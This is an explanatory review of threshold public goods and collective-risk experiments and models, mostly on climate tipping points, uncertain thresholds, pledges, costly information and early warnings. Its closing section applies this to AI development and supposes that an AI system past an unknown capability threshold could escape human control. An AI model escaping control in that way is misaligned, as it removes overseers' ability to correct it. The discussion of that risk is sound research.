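Anwar and Georgalos studied how people respond to seeing others contribute in a public goods game without a threshold, played by 96 students in groups of four. About a quarter behaved like self-interested people who contribute to encourage those who come after them. Most of the others were *conditional cooperators*, who contribute if they see others doing so, and a small minority never contributed. In a threshold game, conditional cooperators could depart from the *c*/*v* rule by continuing to contribute after the group has enough, or by stopping when it is one contribution short.

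In *Communication in a threshold public goods game under ambiguity*, Marini, García-Gallego and Corazzini (2020) let groups of four discuss a good that needed three contributors. The players knew the threshold but were unsure about the quality of the good, so the game is closer to impact uncertainty than to threshold uncertainty. According to Islam and colleagues, unrestricted text chat raised contributions by reducing the harm from ambiguity. The conversations showed that players cared more about reducing ambiguity than about earning as much as possible for the group. Marini and colleagues suggest that people facing uncertainty look for a good enough outcome instead of the best one.

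The topic of discussion also matters. Islam and colleagues asked students to guess the threshold and showed everyone's anonymous guesses on a shared screen before each choice. The 400 students played ten rounds in groups of five. Some knew that their group needed three cooperators. Others knew only that the threshold was between two and four, or between one and five, and did not know the probabilities.

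| Cooperators needed | Cooperation without sharing | Cooperation with sharing | Success without sharing | Success with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.0% | – | 36.5% | – |
| 2 to 4 | 32.3% | 21.5% | 26.9% | 9.3% |
| 1 to 5 | 44.3% | 33.7% | 47.1% | 34.0% |

Sharing guesses lowered cooperation by almost 11 percentage points in both ranges. In the narrower range, some of the fall probably occurred because the students who shared guesses were less cooperative to begin with. A preliminary test classed 31 of the 80 students who did not share guesses as cooperative, but only 12 of the 75 who did. When Islam and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the estimated effect shrank to between five and six points, and it was no longer statistically significant in their model that allowed for lasting differences between students. In the wider range, the groups were more alike and the estimate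 stayed at 10 to 11 points, though its statistical support in the same model was weak.

Islam and colleagues suggest that the guesses added to confusion about how much cooperation was needed, but did not test this explanation. A guess about the threshold also differs from a promise to contribute, because the others learn nothing definite from it about what the guesser will do. If the guess makes the threshold look low, they also have a reason to leave contributing to somebody else.

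## Climate experiments with an uncertain tipping point

Many laboratory studies of climate catastrophe build on a game that Milinski and colleagues introduced in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Six players start with €40 each and share a target of €120. In each of ten rounds, every player gives €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund. If the group reaches the target, the fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, and the players keep the money they have left. If the group falls short, they have a 90% chance of losing that remaining money.

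Everyone knows the target and has good reason to want the group to reach it. If all players give €2 in every round, each finishes with €20, compared with an average of €4 if nobody gives anything. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), which repeated the game with new players, only about half of the groups succeeded. Milinski and colleagues also tested 50% and 10% chances of loss, and most groups across the three versions missed the target. Missing it was sensible at 10%, because a player who gave nothing kept an average of €36.

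A known threshold therefore still leaves a coordination problem. Milinski's players could not talk to each other and could judge the others only by what they had given so far. Once a group had fallen too far behind to reach the threshold, any further contributions were wasted.

### Uncertain losses and uncertain thresholds

Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* lets players communicate first, because real negotiators can always do at least that. The experiment compares an uncertain loss with an uncertain threshold, using the same numbers as the example in Barrett's 2012 lecture.

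At the University of Magdeburg, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student had ten cheap chips worth 10 cents each and ten expensive chips worth €1 each. She could keep or contribute each chip. She also had €20 that she could not contribute, so nobody could lose money overall. Each contributed chip paid 5 cents to every member of the group, including the contributor. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost €15.

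The cheap chips stand for ordinary cuts in emissions and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air, although the instructions did not mention the climate. A player who gives a cheap chip loses 5 cents on balance, but the group gains 40 cents. Giving an expensive chip costs the group 50 cents on balance, so it is worth doing only to avoid the catastrophe. The group has only 100 cheap chips, so if it needs 150 chips, it must also give 50 expensive ones.

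After five practice rounds with changing partners, each group played once for money. Each player first proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone saw these non-binding announcements, and then all the players chose their actual contributions at the same time. When the loss or the threshold was uncertain, every value in the range was equally likely, and a computerised spinning wheel picked one at the end.

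| What the players did not know | Groups certain to avoid the catastrophe | Average chips per group | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 150, loss €15) | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 136 to 159 |
| The loss (€10 to €20) | 10 of 10 | 155.5 | 152 to 161 |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 55 to 107 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 79.9 | 44 to 120 |

Uncertainty about the loss did no harm, as Barrett's theory predicts. When players knew both the threshold and the loss, two groups failed, each because a single player gave far less than she had pledged. When the threshold was uncertain, only four of 20 groups contributed enough to have any chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Their chances ranged from 7% to 20%, and all four lost on the spin of the wheel.

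The students did not seem to share the optimism that Gustafsson and colleagues reported. When Barrett and Dannenberg asked them to guess the threshold, the average guess was close to 150, the true average. Most of the students were risk-averse, based on their answers to a question about a separate gamble, but they gave neither more nor less than the others.

### Testing the dividing line

A range of 100 to 200 is very wide, so the 2012 results do not show how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore added three narrower ranges in their 2014 experiment. It covers 500 students, including the 200 from 2012 who faced a known threshold or the widest range.

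The dividing line for this game follows from the same reasoning as in Barrett's lecture. In a group that has reached full safety, a player who takes back one expensive chip saves 95 cents on balance. If the range is *w* chips wide, the extra risk costs her an average of €15/*w*. She leaves the chip where it is if

15/*w* ≥ 0.95

which means that *w* can be at most 15.8. In Barrett and Dannenberg's notation, this dividing line is *X*/(*c*<sub>B</sub> − *b*), where *X* is the loss, *c*<sub>B</sub> the cost of an expensive chip and *b* what each chip pays to each player. If the range is wider than that, the only equilibrium is for nobody to give anything.

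The next table shows how much a player would gain by taking back one expensive chip from a group that had reached full safety, and then what the groups did. A player counts as keeping her pledge if she gave at least as much as she promised.

| Possible threshold | Gain from taking back a chip | Groups certain to be safe | Average chips per group | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
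| 150 | −€14.05 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | −€0.55 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.45 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 18% |

The results change sharply between the second and third rows. When the threshold was between 145 and 155 chips, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the catastrophe still had a 30% to 80% chance of doing so. When it was between 140 and 160, every group was certain to suffer the catastrophe, because even the most generous group gave 139 chips, one fewer than the lowest possible threshold.

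The slightly higher cost of full safety cannot explain the change. The safe total rose from 155 to 160, which adds 50 cents to the average player's costs, while average contributions fell by 36 chips. The private incentive to take back a chip also changed by less than €1, from a loss of 55 cents to a gain of 20 cents. A player who takes back a chip to gain those 20 cents leaves the ten members together €7 worse off.

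The experiment shows that behaviour changes somewhere between widths of 10 and 20 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested no widths in between, so they could not determine whether the change happens at 15.8.

Groups facing the narrow range also did less well than those that knew the threshold, although both were on the safe side of the line. With ten groups in each condition, the difference could be chance, but there is also a reason to expect it. The line is based on the assumption that each player is sure what the others will do, so a group whose members doubt each other can fail even on the safe side. When the threshold is known, an extra chip saves a player €15 if it brings the group up to the threshold, so a chance of about 6% is enough to justify the cost of 95 cents. When the threshold lies between 145 and 155, a chip is worth at most €1.50 to her, and only if the group's total lands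 inside the range, so she must be about 63% sure that it will.

Dividing the contributions evenly was also harder. Ten players can meet a threshold of 150 by giving 15 chips each, and 56% of players gave that amount. They cannot split 155 evenly, so some have to give 16 chips while others give 15. Almost half of the players got around this by proposing a total of 160.

Barrett and Dannenberg point out that earlier experiments had mostly found an effect only when the range of possible thresholds widened a great deal. The students in McBride's experiment also responded only gradually to their chances of being pivotal. But in Magdeburg, a small change in the range made a large difference, possibly because the players could talk first and so act together when keeping their word was in each player's interest.

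### Why players kept some pledges and broke others

Average pledges hardly changed with the range of possible thresholds. Players pledged an average of 14.7 chips when they knew the threshold and 15.8 when they knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, but their average contributions fell from 15.1 chips to 7.7.

A pledge costs nothing to make, so it is believable only if the player will want to keep it. When the threshold is known and the pledges add up to 150, each player's contribution is needed to reach the threshold if the others keep their pledges. Breaking her pledge would save her a few euros but cost her €15. Once uncertainty about the threshold passes the dividing line, she gains by breaking her pledge even if everyone else keeps theirs.

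The players' responses to low pledges fit this account. In groups that knew the threshold, when pledges totaled less than 150, players gave more than they had pledged to make up the difference. With a range of 145 to 155, low pledges led some players to give more and others to give less. Beyond the line, the total pledged had no clear effect on whether players kept their pledges.

Players also seem to have used pledges for different purposes. When Barrett and Dannenberg asked them why they had pledged what they did, 71% of those who knew the threshold said they wanted to signal their intentions or build trust, while 66% of those facing the widest range said they wanted to encourage others to give. The share who felt strongly that others had betrayed their trust was 10% with a known threshold, 30% just beyond the dividing line, and 16% at the widest range, where few had trusted the pledges.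 The players answered after seeing what everyone had done, so some may have been justifying their choices.

All the players in these games had the same resources, which makes it relatively easy to agree on a fair share. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave the six members of a group different starting sums, from €20 to €60, and kept the known target of €120. As the title indicates, the players shared the effort unfairly. The experiment did not test how inequality and an uncertain threshold interact.

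### When players do not know the odds

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. For many real tipping points, scientists cannot even give the probabilities, which economists call *ambiguity*. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) compared the two situations in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*. They used a version of Milinski's game in which a group that missed the threshold was certain to lose 90% of its remaining money.

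The 180 students played in groups of six. Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240. For the remaining groups, one student went into another room and distributed 52 balls among the same 13 values in any way she liked, without knowing what the balls were for. A ball drawn at the end set the threshold. The players knew about this procedure, but neither they nor the experimenters knew how she had distributed the balls.

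| Threshold | Average total | Lowest and highest | Groups that gave at least €100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €120 | €121.2 | €120 to €126 | 10 of 10 |
| €0 to €240, equal odds | €101.4 | €58 to €122 | 6 of 10 |
| €0 to €240, unknown odds | €83.0 | €26 to €118 | 4 of 10 |

The drop from about €121 to €101 is what a perfectly cooperative group would choose, so it is not evidence that cooperation weakened at that step. Players contribute to protect the money they have left, and every euro they give leaves less to protect. If all 13 thresholds are equally likely, a group that gives €100 has a 46% chance of success, and its members can expect to keep about €72 in total. Giving €120 would raise the chance to 54% but lower the expected amount to about €70. The groups that knew the odds therefore came close to the best total on average, but contributions became less consistent, with some groups giving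 little more than half of that total and others giving too much.

They also gave far more than self-interested players would. In equilibrium, players who care only about their own average payoff give a total of zero, €20 or €40.

The evidence that ambiguity does additional harm is weaker than it appears from the averages. After adjusting for groups' opening proposals and first-round contributions, Dannenberg and colleagues found that groups with unknown odds gave about €11 less over the remaining nine rounds. The standard error was about €7, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the adjustment may hide part of the effect if ambiguity also discouraged people from contributing in the first round.

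Players' first-round contributions predicted the rest of the game better than their proposals did. The group with the lowest total, €26, started with €6, while the most generous group with unknown odds started with €14 and reached €118. Under both kinds of uncertainty, groups that started high tended to stay high. When the threshold was known, the pattern was the reverse, because groups that started slowly had a definite target of €120 and caught up later to reach it.

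Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that early contributions are a credible commitment because, unlike proposals, they cost money. The pattern alone does not prove this, since generous people would also contribute a lot early and continue to do so without influencing each other. But the players' own explanations support the conclusion. Only 3% of those who knew the threshold said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 25% of those who knew only the odds and 40% of those who knew neither.

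### A representative sample

A much larger experiment found no effect of ambiguity. Brañas-Garza, Cabrales and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of ambiguity in strategic environments*, recruited 1,500 people representative of the Spanish population by region, age, gender and education. Each person belonged to a group of five and had €5 in a safe that a thief might empty. The money had a 90% chance of surviving if the group paid enough for better security, and a 10% chance otherwise. The amount needed was either €5 or €10. Some participants knew that these were equally likely, while others knew only that it would be one or the other. For some participants, the chance of theft was ambiguous in a similar way.

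Brañas-Garza and colleagues expected ambiguity to raise contributions because they assumed that people who do not know the odds prepare for the worst case, here a threshold of €10. Suppose the other four players give €2 each. If the odds are equal, a player expects €2.70 if she gives €2 and €2.50 if she gives nothing, so giving gains her only 20 cents. If she assumes that the threshold is €10, she still expects €2.70 if she gives €2 but only 50 cents if she gives nothing, so giving gains her €2.20.

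Participants in the Spanish game gave an average of about €2.70 each, whatever they knew about the threshold. Making the threshold ambiguous lowered the average by an estimated 2 cents, with a margin of error from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 7%. An effect as large as the 18% difference between known and unknown odds in Magdeburg is therefore unlikely in the Spanish game.

The two results do not necessarily conflict. Contributions in the Spanish experiment averaged more than €13 per group, above €10, the higher of the two possible thresholds. If people expected their group to pass €10, the probability that the threshold was only €5 hardly mattered to them. In the Magdeburg experiment, the range of possible thresholds was so wide that no group came close to contributing enough to reach the top of it.

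Preparing for the worst case also has opposite effects in the two games. When the worst case is a threshold of €10, people have a reason to give more, because the group can afford it. A Magdeburg group could reach the worst-case threshold of €240 only by giving all its money, which would leave nothing to protect, so its members have a reason to give nothing. Ambiguity might therefore encourage people to contribute when the group can afford the worst case and discourage them when it would take all their money, although neither experiment tested this directly.

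The Spanish results also differ from Barrett and Dannenberg's on attitudes to risk. Risk-averse participants in Spain gave less and expected others to give less too. The gap was largest when participants knew all the odds and much smaller when the threshold was ambiguous. Every participant faced some uncertainty about the threshold, so the experiment did not test how people behave when they know it.

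### Whether cooperation collapses

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* says that an uncertain threshold causes cooperation "to collapse", which is a fair description of what happened to the groups. In the 2014 experiment, 29 of the 30 groups beyond the dividing line were certain to suffer the catastrophe, and the other had a 93% chance of it.

Theory poorly predicts how much people gave. It predicts that contributions beyond the line fall to zero, but no group gave fewer than 55 chips. Groups gave on average 73% of the safe total when the threshold lay between 140 and 160, 68% when it lay between 135 and 165, and 39% when it lay between 100 and 200. Even at the widest range, the most common contribution was ten chips, the number of cheap chips each player had, and 33% of players described their contribution as a compromise between their own interest and the group's, or said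 that the chips were cheap. Giving all ten cheap chips cost a player a net 50 cents and earned the other nine players €4.50 in total.

Some of this generosity would have occurred without any danger. To measure how much, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, had another 100 students play the same game without the threshold or the €15 loss. Each chip still paid 5 cents to every player, so the game was an ordinary prisoners' dilemma.

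| Threshold | Predicted total | Average total | Players who gave nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49 | 42% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0 | 77 | 30% |
| 150 | 0 or 150 | 151 | – |

Self-interested players would give nothing in either of the first two games, but players gave 28 more chips per group with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. A quarter of the players who faced the uncertain threshold gave at least one expensive chip.

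Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that the players had more to lose. If everyone cooperates fully instead of giving nothing, each player gains €4 without a threshold and €14 with an uncertain one. Their interpretation fits a common finding from other public goods experiments that people give more when contributions benefit the group more, even if giving nothing is still best for each individual. They conclude that warnings about dangerous climate change may have led countries to cut emissions a little more than they otherwise would have, but not enough to avoid the danger.

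The extra 28 chips were worth about €1.40 to each player through the 5-cent payments, but they did almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe because the average total was still below 100, the lowest possible threshold.

That result depends on where the range of possible thresholds begins. In the game of Dannenberg and colleagues, the range started at zero, so every additional €20 improved the group's chances. When each threshold was equally likely, self-interested players would have had at most a 23% chance of success, while a group that gave the actual average of about €101 had a 46% chance. In both games people gave much more than self-interest predicts, but the extra giving helped them avoid the loss only where a partial effort could reach some of the possible thresholds.

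## When players can learn where the threshold lies

In the experiments so far, players knew no more about the threshold when they made their last choice than when they made their first. Real groups can learn more about it, because scientists may detect signs that a tipping point is near, somebody may pay for research, or the group may move closer to the danger and see what happens.

### A warning halfway through the game

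An *early warning signal* is a measurable sign that a system is approaching a tipping point. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether such a signal could restore cooperation in groups that were initially very uncertain about the threshold. At the University of Western Australia, 240 people in groups of six played the ten-round game that Dannenberg and colleagues used. Each player had $40, and groups that missed the threshold faced a 90% loss. Before the first and sixth rounds, players proposed a total for the group and pledged their own contributions.

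Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other 30 knew only that it was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from $0 to $240. Before the sixth round, ten of these groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and another ten learned that it lay between $108 and $132. The average possible threshold was $120 throughout.

| Possible threshold at the end | Best total for the group | Equilibrium total | Average given | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of success |
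|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $120 | $120 | $119.00 | 90% | 90% |
| $0 to $240 (no warning) | $107 | $11 | $101.40 | 30% | 42% |
| $84 to $156 (wide warning) | $156 | $99 | $109.40 | 40% | 38% |
| $108 to $132 (narrow warning) | $132 | $125 | $124.20 | 70% | 61% |

The predictions assume that players choose once in each game and care only about their average payoff. When everyone knows the threshold, giving nothing is also an equilibrium.

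Without a warning, a perfectly cooperative group would again stop short of the average threshold, this time at about $107, because giving more would cost more than it protects on average. At that point the group has $133 left, of which $120 is at risk. Contributing another dollar raises the chance of success by 1/240, so it protects 50 cents on average. A dollar kept is also worth 50 cents on average, since the group has a 44% chance of keeping all of it and a 56% chance of keeping only 10 cents.

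A self-interested player makes the same comparison, but counts only her own money. If the group gives $107 in equal shares, she has about $22 left, and another dollar would protect only 8 cents of it, so she would rather keep the dollar. If everyone reasons this way, contributions fall to a total of about $11, where a player gains as much from giving another dollar as from keeping it. The total stays above zero because a dollar kept in a group that will almost certainly fail is worth little more than 10 cents, so a player loses very little by giving some money away.

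Groups without a warning gave far more than the equilibrium total and came close to the total that was best for the group. Their average was almost the same as the one Dannenberg and colleagues found with a similar range of thresholds.

The narrow warning raised contributions. Over the last five rounds, groups that received it gave significantly more than groups without a warning (*p* = 0.002), and their contributions peaked in the round just after it arrived. The wide warning had no significant effect (*p* = 0.22). Before the warnings, contributions did not differ significantly between any of the four conditions.

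The evidence that the narrow warning made groups more successful is weaker. With ten groups in each condition, the difference between 70% and 30% of groups reaching $120 could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18). The difference in the average chance of success, 61% against 42%, was not significant either. Only the comparison between a known threshold and no warning was significant on both measures, and Hurlstone and colleagues ran the known-threshold groups afterwards instead of assigning people to them at random.

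Groups gave $8 more with the wide warning than without it, but their chance of success was slightly lower. The warning ruled out every threshold below $84, which modest contributions could have met. A group that gives $101.40 has a 42% chance of success when the threshold could be anything up to $240. Its chance is 24% when the range is $84 to $156, and zero when the range is $108 to $132. Better information can therefore lower the chance of success for a group that was relying on a low threshold.

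After the narrow warning, a contribution of $22 each would have removed all risk, but only two of the ten groups reached $132. Hurlstone and colleagues see this as a failure to take precautions, but self-interest would produce the same result. In a group that has reached $132, a player who holds back $2 gains 50 cents on average, while the six players together lose $6.25. The dividing line for this game, below which nobody gains by holding back, is a range of about $18, and the range in the narrow warning was still wider than that.

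Hurlstone and colleagues conclude that the narrow warning moved groups from one equilibrium to another, since the average of $124 is close to the predicted $125. But the groups' average proposal was about $120, so players may instead have aimed for the middle of the range and given a little extra.

The jump in contributions after the narrow warning suggests that early uncertainty did not do the irreparable damage to cooperation that had been feared. *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* reports a similar result from an experiment in which people shared a natural resource. Once they learned exactly where the threshold was, the earlier ambiguity had no lasting effect on whether they avoided crossing it. The paper also concludes that imprecise information, which reduces ambiguity without removing it, may do little to make people use a resource more sustainably.

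Both warnings in the Australian experiment kept the average threshold at $120, but a real warning might show that the danger is closer than people thought. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by the same researchers, examines that case.

### Paying to find out

The Australian players got their warning for free, whereas Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues (2026), in *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, model a population whose members can pay to learn the threshold before they choose. One hundred players meet in random groups of eight, and contributing costs a tenth of a player's money. The threshold can be any number of contributors from zero to eight. If a group falls short of it, each member faces some probability, called the risk, of losing all her remaining money.

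The model is *evolutionary*, which means that players follow fixed rules instead of calculating their best choice. Now and then a player copies someone else, more often someone who earns more, or tries another rule at random. There are four rules:

- never contribute
- always contribute
- pay to see the threshold, and contribute only if it is four or more
- pay to see the threshold, and contribute only if it is below four

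Fernández Domingos and colleagues run the model with four *priors*, meaning probability distributions for the threshold before anyone looks. One makes every threshold equally likely, another clusters around four, a third favours low thresholds (average 2.4), and the fourth favours high ones (average 5.6).

The example of the neighbours and the fallen tree shows how much this information can be worth to one person. Suppose the tree is equally likely to need any number of people from one to five, helping costs £2.50, and a neighbour expects exactly two others to come. She stays home because she has only a one-in-five chance of being pivotal. If she could learn how many people were needed, she would come only when it was three. She would gain £7.50 one time in five, so the information is worth £1.50 to her. If helping cost only £1.50, she would come even without the information. Knowing the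 threshold would save her a wasted trip four times in five, which is worth £1.20.

Information can therefore prompt a player to make a contribution she would otherwise have missed, or spare her one she would otherwise have wasted. Its value is the smaller of these two average gains, and the second can never exceed the cost of contributing. Fernández Domingos and colleagues use this to prove that information is never worth more to a player than a contribution costs. In practice, information has to cost considerably less than a contribution to be worth buying.

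When players could learn the threshold for a tenth of the cost of contributing, groups succeeded more often than they did without the option to buy this information, under every prior and at nearly every level of risk. Between 30% and 50% of the population bought it, depending on the prior. When the information cost as much as contributing, few players bought it, and groups succeeded less often than if nobody had been able to buy it. A player who bought it at that price spent as much as a contribution without adding anything to the public good.

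Even cheap information barely raised average payoffs, except when all thresholds were equally likely. The buyers used the information badly. For example, a player who contributes whenever the threshold is four or more will contribute when it is eight, even if hardly anyone else does. Even before subtracting the price of the information, buyers earned less than someone following the better of the two unconditional rules, under every prior and at every level of risk.

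Such rules can survive because copying in the model depends only weakly on success. A player who compares herself with someone who earned more by a tenth of the starting money copies that person just 57% of the time. So the model shows how cheap information could help a group whose members follow crude rules of thumb, but not what would happen if they responded to their own chances of being pivotal. In a laboratory experiment by Xu and Stangenberg (2025), as described by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, people in a threshold game could buy exact information about an uncertain threshold. Groups provided the good more often when players could buy this information, and more often still when players could see who had bought it.

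### Shared information and false information

If one person's purchase informs her whole group, the information is itself a public good. Fernández Domingos and colleagues add players who use shared information without paying for it, and who contribute nothing if nobody in their group has bought any. Sharing allowed cooperation to take hold at lower risk, with the largest gain when high thresholds were likely. At low risk, buyers earned less than those who relied on them, so each player would have preferred someone else to pay. At higher risk, buyers earned more, because groups in which nobody had bought the information failed more often.

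The information players receive can also be wrong. Fernández Domingos and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that research can reduce from uncertainty that misinformation sustains. They study misinformation on a network where players who buy information about the threshold share it with their neighbours, some of whom pass it on. Random mistakes in passing it on did not lower success, since some made the threshold look too high and others too low. False reports that the threshold was zero, which implied that nobody needed to contribute, lowered success.

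In one large attack, with a prior that favoured high thresholds, 20 of the 100 positions in the network spread this false report, and the success rate fell from 81% to 12%. Part of this drop occurred because the 20 sources never contributed. When the same number of non-contributors stayed silent, the success rate fell to 41%, so the false reports account for the other 29 percentage points. In networks where a few players had many connections, false reports from those players did up to three times as much damage as those from random positions.

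The people who paid for information limited the spread of false reports. Each buyer started a competing chain of true reports, and buyers ignored what others told them. False reports reached 35% of the population when fewer than 5% were buyers, but 6% when more than 15% were. However, fewer people bought information when it was easier to get from others, which weakened this protection. Success recovered once the false sources were gone, although this took thousands of rounds of copying after the largest attack.

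Players in this model believe the first report they hear and never learn to distrust anyone, so a false report leaves them wrongly certain. Conflicting claims about a real threshold might instead leave people unsure what to believe, so the model is better evidence about deception than about manufactured doubt. If misinformation makes the range of possible thresholds seem wider, the earlier results on wide ranges are a better guide.

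### Learning by getting closer

A group may also learn about a threshold from its own past. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds?*, gives the example of a freshwater reservoir that several people share. Rain refills it every year, but if they draw too much in total, saltwater enters and ruins it for good. The users don't know how much is too much, but they know that the amount they draw now is safe because the reservoir is still fresh.

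If players draw more, they learn only whether the new amount is also safe. If it is, they can't tell how close they came to the threshold. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) uses the same kind of learning for a single decision-maker, who learns nothing about the tipping point until reserves fall below their previous minimum.

In Diekert's worked example, the reservoir has a capacity of 100 units, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and 100. Each user's satisfaction is the square root of the amount she draws, and she values next year's satisfaction 80% as much as this year's. His formulas give the following totals, with the risk of ruining the reservoir in brackets.

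| Total already shown to be safe | Best for the group | Five users acting separately | Ten users acting separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39 (13%) | 63 (46%) | 92 (88%) |
| 50 | 50 (none) | 54 (8%) | 75 (50%) |
| 65 | 65 (none) | 65 (none) | 65 (none) |

When the ten users know that 65 units are safe, none of them gains by drawing more, as long as the others don't. One more unit would carry a 3% risk of losing all future water, and each user's safe share is already worth a good deal. When the known safe amount is only 30 units, an extra unit carries a lower risk, and the users have less to lose. Users are therefore less willing to experiment when the known safe amount is larger.

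Users can therefore coordinate on the current total even though they do not know the threshold, because everyone can see the total and knows that staying there is safe. Barrett's countries were in a harder position, because they had to make costly cuts to reach a level that might not be enough. Diekert's users are safe to begin with and put themselves in danger only by taking more. He concludes that the sharp contrast between known and unknown thresholds in one-shot models does not hold when people choose repeatedly.

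This effect is stronger when users are more patient. If next year counted 95% as much as this year, ten users would stay at any safe total above about 43 units, compared with about 64 in the example.

In another equilibrium, the users empty the reservoir immediately, since nobody has a reason to hold back if the others are about to ruin it. In the ten-user example, Diekert finds that caution is still worthwhile for a wide range of safe totals, even if a user thinks there is a 50% chance that all the others will take as much as they can.

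If the cautious users experiment, they do so only once. Going from 50 units to 75 in one step carries a 50% risk of ruin. Two equal steps would carry risks of 25% and then 33%, which combine to the same 50%, and the users would wait longer for the extra water. If the reservoir survives, they stay at 75, which is now the best choice for the group as well.

That single experiment is usually too large, because a user who draws more keeps all the extra water this year while everyone shares the risk. But a self-interested user also ignores the benefit to others of discovering a higher safe level. Diekert cannot rule out that people sometimes experiment too little for this reason, although in the worked example they always experiment too much.

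Users may experiment repeatedly if they cannot increase their use quickly, or if the damage is worse the further they overshoot the threshold. In a version of the model with gradual damage and quite patient users, a single owner expands in several steps, while two users acting separately take one larger step. If the damage appears only some time after users cross the threshold, a level can look safe when it isn't, but the conclusion that users experiment at most once still holds.

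The argument works best when repeating the same action does not increase the risk, as in the reservoir. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, builds up in the atmosphere, so countries that hold their emissions steady keep raising the concentration to levels they have not tried before.

Diekert leaves open whether a threshold would stop helping people coordinate if they could locate it without the risk of crossing it. In the worked example, exact knowledge would help. If the true threshold is 60 units, ten users who know only that 50 is safe will try 75 and ruin the reservoir. If they knew the threshold, they could coordinate on drawing exactly 60, because Diekert's condition for a known threshold holds whenever the threshold is above about 29 units.

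### False, imprecise and late warnings

Real warnings are much less exact. Most climate research on them looks for *critical slowing down*, the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from small disturbances as it loses stability. Researchers usually measure this by how closely each observation resembles the one before. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, set out the method's assumptions, which include a slow and steady approach to the tipping point, small random disturbances and plenty of good data. If any of these fails, the method can miss a tipping point or predict one that never comes. For instance, a large enough random shock can tip a system that was not losing stability.

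Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, adds that the same signals can precede harmless changes and do not show what will happen next. In simulations, for example, the Greenland ice sheet can lose only its northern or southern part instead of collapsing completely. Researchers also cannot check their methods against earlier cases of human-caused climate tipping, because they have not observed any. Smaller systems are easier to test, but the signals do not always help there either. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the signal had no practical use in predicting the collapse of honey bee colonies.

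Even a fairly good signal can produce mostly false alarms if tipping is unlikely. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of tipping within a decade, and a warning appears in 80% of the cases where it will tip and 20% of the cases where it won't. After a warning, the chance of tipping is only about 31%. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that false alarms can lead to expensive, unnecessary action and make people stop believing the warnings. If acting cost nothing, people could act without waiting for a warning.

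Warnings of a tipping point are also imprecise. Players in the Australian experiment learned the exact limits of the new range and had no reason to doubt them. Critical slowing down, by contrast, indicates that a system is becoming less stable. To estimate when it will tip, researchers must assume that the trend will continue, and Du Plessis and colleagues argue that nobody can judge the accuracy of a prediction that has no time limit. A government that receives such a warning still does not know exactly how much countries must do together, which the players needed to know to coordinate.

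Waiting for a clearer signal leaves less time to respond. In *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?*, Diekert and colleagues model a system that sends a warning once an indicator passes a chosen trigger value. Lowering the trigger gives people more time to respond but makes false alarms more likely.

In the Australian game, a late warning can leave a group too little time to be sure of reaching the threshold. A group that contributed steadily at the average rate without a warning would have about $81 after eight rounds. If it then learned that the threshold lay between $108 and $132, and every player gave the maximum of $4 in both remaining rounds, it would finish with about $129, $3 short of the $132 that would guarantee safety.

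## Models of AI development with a danger threshold

Many researchers fear that an AI system above some threshold of capability could escape human control, but nobody knows where that threshold lies. The climate results apply only partly to AI, because the dangers from AI and climate change build up in different ways.

### When the most capable system sets the risk

In the climate game, contributions add up, so one country can make up for another's shortfall. In many models of AI development, the risk depends only on the most capable system anyone has built. If four developers stop at a safe level but a fifth goes further, all five face the same danger as if nobody had stopped. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome.

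A developer's restraint is therefore pivotal if everyone else stops and a lost cause if anyone else goes further. It is never redundant, because no other developer can stop on its behalf. The developers are in the same position as five neighbours dealing with a tree that takes all five of them. If ten developers each stop with a probability of 90%, independently of one another, all ten stop 35% of the time. Once one has gone further, the others can catch up with it without adding any risk.

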